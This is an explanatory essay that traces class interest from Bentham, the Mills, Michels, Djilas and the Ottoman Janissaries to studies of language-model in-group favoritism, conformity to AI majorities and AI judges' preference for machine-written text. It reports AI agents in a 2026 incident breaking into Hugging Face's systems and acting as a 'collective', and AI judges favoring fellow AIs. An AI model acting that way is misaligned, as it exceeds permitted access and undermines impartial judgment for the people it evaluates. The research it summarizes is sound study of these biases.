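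People can sincerely hold both interest-begotten prejudices, which grow out of their own interest, and adoptive ones, which they absorb from others. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to find out what produces the belief and keeps it in place. Bentham proposed paying judges salaries instead of fees, which would bring their interest closer to the public's. If fees had distorted their idea of justice, then judges on salaries, or at least the next generation of them, should have come to see the old rules differently. A prejudice they had merely absorbed from their teachers would have survived the change in pay.

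### Whether power always produces a class interest

In *Government*, an essay first published in 1820 for the Encyclopaedia Britannica, James Mill (1773–1836) argued that any ruling group would exploit the public unless something stopped it. He reasoned that government exists because people will take what they want from anyone weaker than themselves, and that rulers share this nature but are made stronger than everyone else by their office.

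Mill considered the objection that a few rulers might soon have enough, so a small ruling group would take less from the public than a large one. He answered that people want power as a means to everything else they want, so their demand for it has no limit, either in how many people they want to control or in how completely. He thought the community as a whole could make mistakes but could not have an interest opposed to its own.

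Since a whole community cannot meet to govern itself, James Mill proposed that voters elect representatives for short terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Mill* explains that representatives who expect to return to ordinary life have a reason to promote the interests of the people they will rejoin. Mill called the result an "identity of interests."

The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay attacked the essay in the *Edinburgh Review* in 1829. He objected to deducing a theory of government from a few assumptions about human nature, warning that "a fallacy may lurk in a syllogism as well as in a metaphor." Mill had written that Denmark was as well governed under its absolute kings as any country in Europe, but he set this evidence aside because he thought the surface of history gave no certain answer. Macaulay thought such exceptions disproved a supposed law of human nature.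 He pointed out that rulers have a reason not to plunder, because they want other people's good opinion. He also argued that if "interest" means whatever a person turns out to prefer, then the claim that people follow their interests is true but doesn't help predict what they will do.

Macaulay also used Mill's reasoning against him. Mill's essay allowed women to be denied the vote because the interests of almost all of them were supposedly included in those of their fathers or husbands. Macaulay replied that men had used their power over women for their own benefit throughout history, as Mill's theory should have led him to expect. He added that a poor majority could gain for a generation by plundering the rich, so even rule by the many could serve a sinister interest.

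Mill's proof starts from people's desire for pleasure and for power over others, so even if he was right about human rulers, it doesn't apply to a system that wants neither. Macaulay's criticism implies that an observer cannot infer an AI system's class interest from its power alone, or rule one out only by reasoning about what such a system must be like. Either conclusion requires evidence about how particular systems behave.

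In chapter 6 of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill keeps his father's fear of sinister interests but applies it to majorities too. He holds that people act on what they suppose their interest to be, which may not be what would really benefit them. He also argues that people who gain power come to see their own separate interest as much more important, and that the deference they receive persuades them that they deserve special treatment. A person could therefore enter office without a strong class interest and develop one there. Mill wanted to balance the representation of employers and laborers so that neither side could outvote the other and the fair-minded minority on each side would hold the deciding votes.

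### Groups that set out to abolish privilege

In *Political Parties* (1911), the German-born sociologist Robert Michels looked for class interest in socialist parties and trade unions, above all the German Social Democratic Party, because they were committed to equality and democracy. He found that a few leaders controlled them. A large organization needs full-time officials, and those officials acquire skills, information and control of the party's newspapers and money. Ordinary members are busy, often grateful to their leaders, and seldom attend meetings. An official who used to be a manual worker would also find it painful to return to his old job, so he gains a personal stake in staying in office. According to Michels, such leaders come to identify the party with themselves and sincerely regard an attack on their position as an attack on the cause.

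Michels called this tendency the "iron law of oligarchy," but it has exceptions. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes one in the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union in which two organized parties competed for office and regularly replaced each other's leaders. The book partly attributes this to printers' good wages and high standing, which meant that an official who lost an election had less to fear from returning to his trade. The case supports Michels's account of how oligarchy arises, but refutes the idea that it is inevitable.

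The Yugoslav politician Milovan Djilas described a more extreme case from the inside. He had been one of the country's most powerful Communists before he broke with the party, and he was in prison when *The New Class* appeared in 1957. The Communists had abolished most private ownership of factories and land, believing this would end classes. Djilas argued that party officials had become a new owning class because they alone decided how to use the nationalized property and distribute its income. They received better housing, cars and country villas, and party membership controlled entry to the best positions. Plato had expected that guardians without private wealth would have little reason to exploit the city. If Djilas was right, control over common property can give rulers much of what private ownership would.

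Djilas thought the typical member of this class did not know he belonged to it. Such a person did not think of himself as an owner or take account of his privileges. He believed he was serving an idea and that society would collapse without the party. This is a clear example of interest-begotten prejudice, but Djilas opposed the people he described, who had removed him from power, and he based his account of their state of mind mostly on knowing them personally.

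In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Robert Dahl treated Lenin's theory of a revolutionary vanguard as a modern form of guardianship. Lenin held that the party understood the workers' true interests better than most workers did. Supporters of guardianship often compare rulers to doctors, whom sensible people obey because doctors know more. Dahl replied that a patient can still refuse treatment or find another doctor, whereas the subjects of guardians have given up the final decision and have no reliable way to remove guardians whose virtue fails. His argument applies even to guardians who begin sincerely, because people in power are liable to confuse their own good with everyone's, and those excluded from power cannot easily correct them.

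### The Janissaries

The Janissaries, the standing infantry of the Ottoman sultans, are perhaps the best example of a force designed to have no interests of its own. The sultans formed the corps in the second half of the fourteenth century, at first largely from prisoners of war. They came to rely on a levy called the devshirme, in which officials took boys from Christian families, mostly in the Balkans. The boys converted to Islam, worked for Turkish families in the countryside for several years, and then trained in barracks. They were legally the sultan's slaves and depended on him for food, pay and promotion. They were not allowed to marry or practice a trade while they served.

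An early seventeenth-century writer on the laws of the Janissary corps explained why the Ottomans recruited Christian boys instead of Muslims. The sons of Muslim families, he wrote, would have relatives in the provinces who would use the connection to oppress their neighbors and avoid taxes. He believed that converted Christian boys would turn against their own kin. Like Plato, the Ottomans tried to make soldiers loyal by separating them from family and property. But the Janissaries owed their loyalty to one man, the sultan, whereas Plato wanted his guardians to love the whole city.

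The arrangement produced an effective army, but the soldiers still had common interests. In 1446, when the ban on marriage was still in force, Janissaries at Edirne rebelled after the government reduced the silver in the coins it paid them, and they won a raise. New sultans also came to owe them a bonus on taking the throne, which gave the corps a stake in changes of ruler. Even soldiers with no wife, shop or family estate had both interests, because they were paid troops stationed close to the government.

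During the sixteenth century the sultans relaxed the ban on Janissaries marrying. Married soldiers had households to support and sons who needed careers, and by the second half of the century those sons were entering the corps. Other Muslims obtained places through money or connections, and the levy of Christian boys gradually died out. The corps grew from about 12,000 men in the 1560s to more than 35,000 in the early seventeenth century. Inflation had reduced the value of their pay, so many worked as butchers, porters or coffeehouse keepers and used their military status to escape taxes and trade guild rules. By the eighteenth century, people were buying and selling the certificates that entitled the holder to a Janissary's pay, and some who collected it had never been soldiers.

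The Janissaries also resisted attempts to replace or reform them. In 1622, amid reports that Sultan Osman II planned to raise a new army, they helped depose him, and he was killed soon afterward. In 1807 they joined a revolt that brought down Selim III, who had created a separate European-style force. Mahmud II prepared more carefully, and when the Janissaries rebelled in 1826 against his order to form newly drilled units, he had loyal artillery fire on their barracks. Thousands died, and he abolished the corps.

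Some of the evidence for this story of decline comes from court writers and reformers who had reasons to blame the Janissaries. Modern historians, including Cemal Kafadar and Baki Tezcan, have stressed that the later Janissaries had close ties to Istanbul's artisans and shopkeepers and sometimes limited what a sultan could do. On this view, marriage and trade made them less useful to the sultan but gave them more in common with the people of the city. A personal stake can improve a guardian's judgment if the public shares it.

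The sultans screened recruits for existing interests, but this could not exclude interests the soldiers would acquire in service. Similarly, an organization might check that an AI judge gains nothing from its verdicts on the day it begins work. That check would miss a stake the judge acquired later, for example if its operators gave it a long-running project to protect.

One weakness of the comparison is that the Janissaries arrived with ordinary human needs, which their position gave them new ways to meet, whereas a language model might not want anything. If it doesn't, giving it more power would make its errors more serious without giving it an interest of its own. To find out, researchers would have to study the model both before and after its role changed.

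### Features to compare with AI favoritism

Of the following features, only the first, a shared gain, is essential for a bias to count as class interest. The others are evidence about whether such an interest is at work, though some could have a different cause. Any of them may be missing from a real case. For example, new rulers may not yet control who joins them, and an established class may face no check worth attacking.

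- The members gain something when one of them wins, or when decisions favor their kind, as English lawyers did from every additional step in a lawsuit.
- They can recognize one another, and they treat a party differently once they recognize it as one of their own.
- They influence who joins or succeeds them, and choose people or systems that will continue the favoritism.
- They resist correction by hiding what they do, discrediting outside reviewers or finding another route when someone closes the old one.
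- Their beliefs about merit follow their advantage, and change when the advantage moves elsewhere.
- Their favoritism grows as their position gives them more to protect.

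## Group favoritism when nobody gains

The members of Bentham's legal profession shared a gain, and so did the Janissaries, so the gain may have caused their favoritism. Social psychologists have tested whether people favor their own group even without a shared gain. In the best-known experiments they did, although psychologists still disagree about whether the gain had really been removed. Researchers have since run versions of these experiments on language models, and the results bear on whether an AI judge might favor other AIs merely because they share a label.

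### The minimal group experiments

*Social Categorization and Intergroup Behaviour* (1971), by Henri Tajfel, Michael Billig, Robert Bundy and Claude Flament, describes two experiments on how little it takes to make people favor their own group. The subjects were schoolboys from a suburb of Bristol, England. In one experiment, 64 boys guessed how many dots had flashed on a screen, and the experimenters told each boy privately whether he tended to guess too high or too low. In the other, 48 boys chose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky, and the experimenters told each boy that he was grouped with others who shared his taste. They had actually assigned all the boys to groups at random.

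Each boy then sat alone and divided small sums of money between pairs of other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group. He could not award himself anything. Psychologists call this a minimal group experiment because the groups have no history, purpose or contact between members.

The boys made their choices from payoff matrices, which were printed tables with one row for each recipient. Each boy picked a column, which set both payments. In the first column of one 13-column matrix, a boy from his own group received 7 points and a boy from the other group received 1. Each step added one point for his own group and two for the other, so the middle column gave 13 to each and the last gave 19 and 25. A boy who wanted his group to have as much money as possible would choose 19 and 25. Choosing 7 and 1 made sense only if he cared more about his group's lead than about its money.

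The boys usually split the money almost evenly when both recipients belonged to the same group, but most gave more to their own group when the recipients came from different ones. Fairness still influenced them, and many choices were compromises. But in matrices like this one, they leaned toward the end that gave their group less money and a bigger lead over the other group, which a simple wish to enrich their group cannot explain.

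### Favors that might come back

Tajfel and John Turner later explained the result with social identity theory, which holds that people draw part of their identity from the groups they belong to and think better of themselves when their group compares well with others. On this account, a boy who gives his group a six-point lead gains only a feeling, which by Feinberg's standard gives him a motive but no stake.

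The Dutch psychologist Jacob Rabbie thought the boys did have something to gain. They could not pay themselves, but each went home with whatever the others had awarded him. If a boy expected members of his group to favor one another, he had a reason to favor them too. Rabbie, Schot and Visser tested this in a study published in 1989. Participants who would receive money only from their own group favored it, while those who would receive money only from the other group gave more to that group.

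In a 1993 experiment, Karp, Jin, Yamagishi and Shinotsuka removed the mutual dependence by telling some participants that they would get a fixed payment whatever anyone else decided. These participants divided money between members of the two groups without favoring their own group. Toshio Yamagishi concluded that people help members of their group because they expect someone in the group to help them in turn, even if it isn't the person they helped.

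André Gagnon and Richard Bourhis got a different result from a similar design in a 1996 study. They fixed some participants' rewards in advance, and those participants discriminated as much as the ones whose rewards depended on others.

*Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation*, a 2014 meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu, suggests that each side is partly right. It pools experiments in which people could give something up to help someone else, and it measures favoritism as *d*, the average difference between how people treated insiders and outsiders, divided by the spread in individual behavior. Overall, *d* was 0.32, a small to medium effect. It was 0.42 in games where the players' results depended on one another and 0.19 where one person decided how much to give a passive recipient. Favoritism was also stronger when both people knew each other's group, as Yamagishi's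 theory predicts, since a favor builds a reputation only if others can tell it went to an insider.

So the prospect of favors in return seems to explain a good part of group favoritism in people, but some remains without it. The remaining 0.19 may reflect the attachment that Tajfel and Turner described, and it may also reflect habit. In ordinary life, insiders often return favors, and people may keep favoring insiders in a laboratory where no favor can be returned. Such a person would have no stake when deciding, although past stakes had formed the habit. A language model could be one step further removed, having copied the habit from the writing of people who had the stake.

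### Seven wrong answers

The closest test of whether models trust their own group uses a design by the psychologist Solomon Asch. In the 1950s, Asch asked people which of three lines matched another line after several actors had given the same wrong answer. His participants went along with the actors about 32% of the time. In 1990, Dominic Abrams and colleagues found that conformity rose to 58% when the wrong answers came from the participant's own group and fell to 8% when they came from another group.

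Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted this for 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used nine sets of questions, including a text version of the line test, school science and logic puzzles. A model first answered each question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again in a new conversation, preceded by answers the researchers had written for seven fictional participants, who all chose the same wrong option. In the group conditions, each participant's answer carried a label, and the instructions told the model which group it belonged to. The conformity rate is the share of these trials in which the model switched from its correct answer to the participants' wrong one.

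| Who gave the wrong answer | Conformity, answer only | Conformity, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with no label | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| AI assistants | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| Humans | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Models of the same family | 16.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT models (the other family) | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| The model's own color group | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| The other color group | 4.2% | 4.8% |

When the models answered directly, labeling the seven participants as AI raised conformity by about four percentage points. Labeling them as human lowered it slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance. The largest change came when the researchers told a model that it was in Group Blue, without explaining what the groups were. It then followed a wrong majority from Group Green less than a third as often as an unlabeled majority.

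Loyalty may not explain the result for AI participants, because a model might reasonably think that seven AI assistants are more likely to be right about school science than seven strangers. This reasoning can't explain the result for the color groups, since being in Group Blue is unrelated to what anyone knows. The color result is therefore better evidence of favoritism than the AI result, which may reflect both favoritism and a guess about competence.

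A human who answered correctly did not reduce conformity either. When six AI assistants gave the wrong answer and one human gave the right one, the models followed the AI majority 20.0% of the time, compared with 17.4% when seven AI assistants all gave the wrong answer. In Asch's experiments, one correct ally cut conformity to about 5.5%.

These effects are modest, and the models kept their right answers in most trials. Soffer and colleagues also tested fairly small models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, none of which is among the strongest now in use.

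### Agents dividing points

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents give rather than whom they believe, and stayed closer to Tajfel's design. The researchers divided 64 agents into two groups and had each agent split points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 columns in a payoff matrix. More for one recipient always meant less for the other. The three kinds of matrix differed in how many points the outsider lost for each point the insider gained.

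When all the participants were agents, their choices shifted toward their own group in all three kinds of matrix, compared with choices between two members of the same group. When the researchers told the agents that the other group was all human, the shift disappeared and choices moved back toward the middle. Wang and colleagues infer that the models absorbed a tendency to favor insiders from human writing, and separately learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which restrains that tendency when an agent believes it is dealing with a person.

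In both experiments, models did not penalize humans as they penalized other outsiders. Wang's agents gave fellow agents no more than they gave humans, but Soffer's models gave extra weight to the answers of fellow AIs. If both results carried over to the foundation's grant program, the judge would not award an AI agent extra money for being an AI, but it might believe an AI reviewer's report more readily than a person's.

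Small biases can also build up when agents interact repeatedly. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) ran simulations in which 20 agents, split evenly between groups called Kappa and Tilon, interacted for 500 turns. At each turn, an agent met a randomly chosen partner and could compliment it, cooperate with it, propose an alliance, criticize it, gossip, or do little or nothing. These actions raised or lowered trust scores, which started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

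Lee tested six small models. When the agents could not see group labels, their average trust in insiders and outsiders differed by at most 0.008. When the labels were visible, the agents trusted insiders more, by 0.014 to 0.100 depending on the model. They directed compliments and offers of cooperation to insiders slightly more often, but did not criticize or gossip more. Anyone who counted only the types of action, without noting who received them, would have missed the bias.

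In another version, Lee limited each agent to using the most valuable actions on two of every ten turns. Theories that trace group hostility to competition over resources predict more favoritism under scarcity, but favoritism did not increase significantly in any of the six models. In the most biased model, the gap fell from 0.100 to 0.062. The test is imperfect because the limit also blocked some of the actions an agent could have used to show favoritism.

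A second paper by Lee, *Toward a Social Psychology of AI* (2026), returned to single allocations and again found that agents in arbitrary groups favored their own. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) points out that the agents gave up nothing by doing so. The same weakness affects every other published one-shot minimal group study of language models that Chen could find.

Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models on both versions of the task. In one, an agent split ten points between an insider and an outsider. In the other, it could also keep points for itself. Among the 12 OpenAI models that showed a sizable effect, the insider's typical lead over the outsider was about 6 points when the agent could not keep any and about 2 when it could. One test of whether a judge has a stake is whether it will give something up, and favoritism based only on a group label mostly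 fails that test.

One of Chen's results conflicts with the theory that models, like Yamagishi's participants, favor insiders because they expect favors back. The free version included the sentence "you receive nothing either way." When Chen deleted that sentence, the share of choices that gave all ten points to one recipient fell from over half to a quarter. The model therefore made one-sided choices more often when told it would gain nothing, whereas people in the 1993 experiment stopped favoring their group when they could gain nothing from it. Chen suggests that a free choice encourages the model to play the part of a group member.

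Three of the more recent models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split the points almost exactly evenly whether or not giving was free. A model can therefore be capable without showing favoritism based on a label.

### A bias without a motive

Soffer and colleagues offer an explanation they call "bias without a motive." Humans evolved in small groups, where trusting insiders and being wary of strangers was useful. They write that a model has "no group to belong to, no reputation to protect, no cost for standing alone." It learned from text in which people trust their own side and doubt the other, and it reproduces the pattern without the reasons humans had for it. They think this may be why the effects are weaker in models than in people and why reasoning suppresses them.

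Some independent evidence suggests that models can pick up the pattern from text. In *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023), Tiancheng Hu and colleagues studied how models continue sentences about "we" and "they." Models that had completed only the first stage of training, on ordinary text, already wrote warmly about insiders and with hostility about outsiders. According to Tech Policy Press' *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias*, models' writing became roughly five times more hostile toward outsiders after further training on politically partisan text. Chatbots trained with human feedback produced less hostile text. These results show that the text a model learns from can change how it writes about groups, but they don't show that the same cause explains whose answers it believes.

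The effect of reasoning is weaker support than it first appears. Reasoning halved the baseline rate of conformity to unlabeled participants, from 13.3% to 6.7%, which left less room for differences between groups. The AI label raised conformity by about 31% of baseline without reasoning and about 21% with it, and the increase was no longer statistically significant. Part of the favoritism seems to have disappeared because the models relied less on other participants' answers. But the penalty on outsiders shrank by more, from 42% of baseline to 17% on average across the three kinds of group, so reasoning probably also weakened the influence of labels.

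It is also unclear whom a model would count as an insider. People wrote most of the text that models learn from, and in that text "we" means humans. A model that copied this directly would side with humans against machines. To favor AIs, a model must have learned a more general rule, such as trusting whoever is on its own side, and then applied it to the side its instructions gave it. Soffer and colleagues' instructions made this easy by referring to "AI assistants like you."

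Several other studies suggest that the favoritism is mostly a response to what a model reads about the others, such as a label. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, gave agents invented personalities and found that they accepted wrong answers more often from agents with similar personalities. The difference shrank toward zero when the researchers hid the descriptions. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gave some agents false model-family labels and attributed the effect to the visible label.

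Chen's experiments with invented histories give the best reason to revise the explanation. Before the test decisions, agents usually played ten rounds and saw how members of each group treated one another. After rounds in which each group had favored itself, most models heavily favored their own group, even when giving meant losing points themselves. In people, that sacrifice would suggest a real attachment or the hope of a return. Chen then replaced the real rounds with invented histories. After reading that each group had favored itself, one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, favored insiders by about 9 points. After a history of even splits, the gap was close to zero. When the history showed its own group favoring the other, the model favored outsiders by about 9 points.

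The reversal occurred in all 18 models, although its size varied widely. The models seem ready to do what their group does, and the label identifies the group. A fixed habit of favoring insiders would have been harder to reverse. The models are still copying without an obvious motive, but much of what they copy is in the record of the conversation, and only some of it comes from training.

Models' training data includes descriptions of minimal group experiments and their usual results, so a model in any of these studies could simply be repeating the textbook result. The reversal is some evidence against this, because a model doing so would not favor the other group. But recognizing the experiment can still distort particular measurements. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that one OpenAI model refused to make the allocation in 14.4% of trials when the prompt did not name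 the experiment and in 23.8% when it did. Such refusals leave researchers with data only from the trials in which the model made a choice.

Such a bias could also come from sources other than human text. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* describes agents that learned from images and rewards, without any human writing. They came to favor one color group over another because they had more experience with it and had learned to associate its appearance with reward. Language models also receive rewards during post-training. If some of their favoritism began there, it would be closer to a habit formed when they had something to gain than to something copied from human text.

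Whether the bias has a motive is a separate question from where it came from. In Soffer's experiment, a model's answer had no consequences for it, so it had no incentive on that occasion. The human participants who depended on no one had no incentive either, and some of them still favored their group. Ruling out a motive in the model would require an experiment that varied what it could gain and found that its favoritism stayed the same.

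One of Chen's experiments comes fairly close to testing this. Two members of an agent's own group stole points from it over five rounds while the others went along with them. Chen then compared ways to repair the damage. On GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent's favoritism toward its group fifteen rounds later was 2.3 points if nobody did anything, 6.9 if the culprits returned what they had taken, and 9.3 if the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the culprits but the agent did not get its points back. The order was the same on most of the models. If the agent valued its group for what it received, restitution should have had the largest effect, whereas an agent following the group's standards would respond to the reprimand.

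### How close this comes to class interest

Copied favoritism can affect outsiders much as a class interest does. An agent that gives its compliments, points or trust to insiders leaves less for everyone else, whatever its reason. Such favoritism can also last even if nobody gains from it. Chen found that agents favored newcomers they had never met if the newcomers carried the right label. If newcomers copy what they see, a group that begins by favoring itself may go on doing so. Bentham's lawyers also passed their prejudices on to their successors, but in their case fees continued to keep the rules in place.

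GPT-6 Astra opened Chen's games with even splits, saw other agents do the same and stayed fair throughout. When Chen instead showed it a history in which each group favored itself, it gave insiders 5.6 points more than outsiders. A few examples could not have changed the lawyers so easily, because each lawyer would have lost income by giving up the old rules.

Chen's agents also differed from a ruling class in how they treated individuals. Given a choice between an insider who had been stingy to them and an outsider who had been generous, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, and only the four smallest favored the insider. The 11 models' choice could reflect fairness or simple repayment, but either would limit solidarity.

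If the members of a group gain from favoritism, they have a reason to find new ways of recognizing one another when someone removes the old ones. In the experiments by Lee and Lei, hiding the labels or descriptions almost ended the favoritism. We would expect this if the favoritism were a copied habit, but the agents had little else to identify their group by, since Lee's groups were arbitrary and differed only in name. An AI judge reading grant applications without labels would still have the style of the text as a clue to whether an AI wrote them.

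It is less clear whether agents would leave their group if they stood to gain by it. Chen offered agents in rich, middling and poor groups a free move to a different group, 2,304 times in all. On eight of the 15 OpenAI models no agent accepted, and on six more at most a tenth did. These refusals could reflect loyalty without self-interest, but staying may also have been the profitable choice. The agents usually explained that their own group had returned their support, and on most models the poor groups gained more points during play than the rich ones did.

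All of these agents were playing for points they could not use. Agents with real tasks can have more reason to support one another. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had separate tasks, but they exchanged discoveries, divided the work, adopted one another's goals and at times called themselves a "collective." When one agent's success helps another finish its task, they have something like the pooled interest that Feinberg described, at least in the functional sense.

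Training could have a similar effect. Soffer and colleagues warn that developers who train agents in teams and reward them for working together may strengthen the agents' favoritism toward other AIs. A model might then start with a habit copied from people and later be rewarded for it, much as the Janissaries acquired their interests only once they were in service.

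## The preference for machine-written text

In most of the group experiments, researchers told the models which group each participant belonged to. A grant application usually carries no such label, so if the foundation's judge gives two extra points to the chatbot-written river plan, it must be responding to something in the text. Some researchers have measured AI-AI bias by comparing how often models and people choose a machine-written text over a human one, and others have tested for self-preference.

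### Products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiments on AI-AI bias, reported in *AI–AI bias*. They collected 109 product descriptions from a shopping website, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries, all written by people. Five language models then wrote their own versions. For products, the models worked from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. For papers, they read everything except the abstract. For films, they received only the title and year, and relied on what they had learned in training.

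The same five models then acted as judges. Each judge read the human version and a machine version and recommended one product, one paper for a literature review, or one film to buy. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and did not say which version a human had written.

The machine-written versions might have been better, so Laurito and colleagues gave research assistants the same choices, also without saying which versions were machine-written. Laurito and colleagues count as AI-AI bias only how much more often models choose the machine-written versions than people do.

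| What the text described | People choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing GPT-4's version | People choosing GPT-3.5's version | Models choosing GPT-3.5's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

People disliked GPT-4's product descriptions, but the models overwhelmingly preferred them. The gap was much smaller for paper abstracts, which are closer to a grant application. Models chose GPT-4's abstracts 78% of the time and people chose them 61% of the time, so only the 17-point difference counts as bias. For film summaries, the gap was 12 points when GPT-4 wrote them and disappeared when GPT-3.5 did.

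Only 13 people took part, six for each kind of text, and Laurito and colleagues describe this part of the study as preliminary. One or two people with unusual tastes could have moved the human figures by several points. That might explain the film result, but hardly the 53-point gap on products. The five models are also old and far weaker than the systems now in use. The newest, Qwen2.5 72B, came out in September 2024.

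Some judges also tended to choose whatever came first. GPT-4 recommended the first film in 73% of its choices. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this habit from favoring the human or machine version, but the habit can still hide part of a real preference. Suppose a judge picks the first item 80% of the time, based on position alone, and chooses the machine's version in 90% of the remaining cases. It will choose the machine's version only 58% of the time overall, because its choices based on position split evenly between human and machine.

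### Whether the machine versions were better

*Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a published letter by Yu (2025), questions whether the models were discriminating against people at all. Nobody told the models who wrote each text, so they may have responded to regularities of style without identifying an AI. Yu adds that some human texts may have been less polished, in which case part of the preference was deserved. If developers train models to communicate effectively, a preference for machine-written text might reflect efficiency more than prejudice.

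Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answer that professionals often write product descriptions and that scientists take great care over their abstracts. They also point out that whether a text is effective depends on who reads it. If a description attracts models and puts people off, calling it effective just restates the finding. They accept that style may be the whole cause, but they would then call the preference a "halo effect," in which the judge treats the style of a description as evidence that the thing described is better. This is still a mistake, and it still disadvantages people who write without AI. Laurito and colleagues worry that such disadvantages could accumulate.

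The product experiment supports Kulveit's side best, because both descriptions concerned the same product and the judge had to recommend a product. Bias is harder to identify in a grant program, where better prose can legitimately raise an application's score if clarity is one of the foundation's criteria. The research assistants' preferences might also be a poor guide to what an expert would find clear. Expert readers would have to assess the same applications to establish how much of the judge's preference was bias.

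A medical experiment gives stronger reason to doubt that models are responding to quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues found AI judges favoring AI-written clinical answers over human ones. The preference seemed to depend more on length and wording than on whether the judge could tell who wrote an answer. In one test, long answers still scored well after the researchers attached them to unrelated questions.

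### Separating shared taste from an own-model premium

When a model chooses its own text over a person's, it may favor all machine-written text or only its own. To tell which, researchers need several models that judge one another's writing as well as their own. Suppose models A, B and C each rewrite a batch of human-written grant applications, and each then compares all three sets of rewrites with the originals. The invented figures below give the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the rewrite, first if the models share only a general preference for machine-written text, then if each also has an extra preference for its own.

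| Who rewrote the applications | Judge A, shared taste only | Judge B, shared taste only | Judge C, shared taste only | Judge A, premium added | Judge B, premium added | Judge C, premium added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 80 | 75 | 94 | 80 | 75 |
| Model B | 75 | 70 | 65 | 75 | 79 | 65 |
| Model C | 65 | 60 | 55 | 65 | 60 | 64 |

With shared taste alone, judge A chooses its own versions 85% of the time, the highest figure in that half of the table. All three judges like A's writing best, and judge A chooses machine-written text more readily than the others do, whichever model wrote it. Those two facts fully explain the 85%, so it isn't evidence of self-preference. The three cells in which a model judges itself (85, 70 and 55) average 70, and so do the other six. In the other half of the table, each of those three cells is 9 points higher, which raises their average to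 79 and makes the own-model premium 9 points.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, applied this reasoning to the experiments by Laurito and colleagues, using the following model:

*y* = *μ* + writer effect + judge effect + *γ* (only if the writer and the judge are the same model) + error

Here *y* is the share of choices in which a given judge picked a given model's text over the human one, and *μ* is the overall average. The writer effect measures how often the judges as a group pick that model's text. The judge effect measures how often that judge picks machine-written text, whichever model wrote it. The own-model premium, *γ*, is what remains after these effects when a model judges its own text.

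Żatuchin rebuilt the three five-by-five tables from 21,828 valid choices in the public data. Five judges can be matched with five writers in 120 ways, and only one pairs every judge with its own text. To test whether a given *γ* could be a coincidence, Żatuchin calculated a premium for all 120 matchings, as if each were the true one. The *p*-value is the share of matchings with a premium at least as large as the real one.

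| Kind of text | Judging own text | Judging other models' text | Premium *γ* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +0.013 | 0.24 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −0.010 | 0.74 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +0.054 | 0.07 |
| All three together | | | +0.019 | 0.14 |

The models' combined extra preference for their own text is 1.9 percentage points, and 17 of the 120 arrangements produced one at least that large. A model favored its own text more than the other models did in 4 of 15 cases, where chance would give 3. The models' shared preference for machine-written text is far larger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

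The combined test could still have missed a small premium. It had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points and an 80% chance of detecting one of 3.4, but it provides little evidence about smaller ones. The film data were especially unstable. When GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries in three runs, it chose them 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. The test on films alone would probably miss a premium of 5 points. Only two of the models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, came from the same company, so the data can't show whether models favor text from their own company's models.

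Position effects could also make a single figure misleading. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions only 63% of the time, much less often than it chose other models' descriptions, but the order of presentation decided most of those choices. Among the products where Llama made the same choice in both orders, it picked its own version 83% of the time, about as often as it picked other models' versions.

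Żatuchin owns a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this commercial interest in the question. The counts behind the calculation are public, so other researchers can repeat it.

The only comparable table that Żatuchin found shows a different result. Tan and colleagues (2024) had four models answer questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection of documents and one written by a model. The models favored passages they had written themselves by 14.8 points. However, a passage written by a model contains the answer that model would already give, so the model may be favoring the content regardless of the prose.

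Laurito's five models showed no clear extra preference for their own text, which counts against one kind of self-interest. A judge acting to benefit its own model or developer should have favored its own text over a rival's. A model from Alibaba chose text by a model from OpenAI over text by a person. This pattern could still reflect an interest shared by all AI systems as a class, but similar training could also produce it, since the five models learned from much of the same writing.

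### Self-recognition and familiarity

Most research on self-preference compares one model's output with another's rather than with human writing. The comparison with human writing matters in practice because the same models increasingly both write and judge text, as Xu, Li and Jiang observe in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025).

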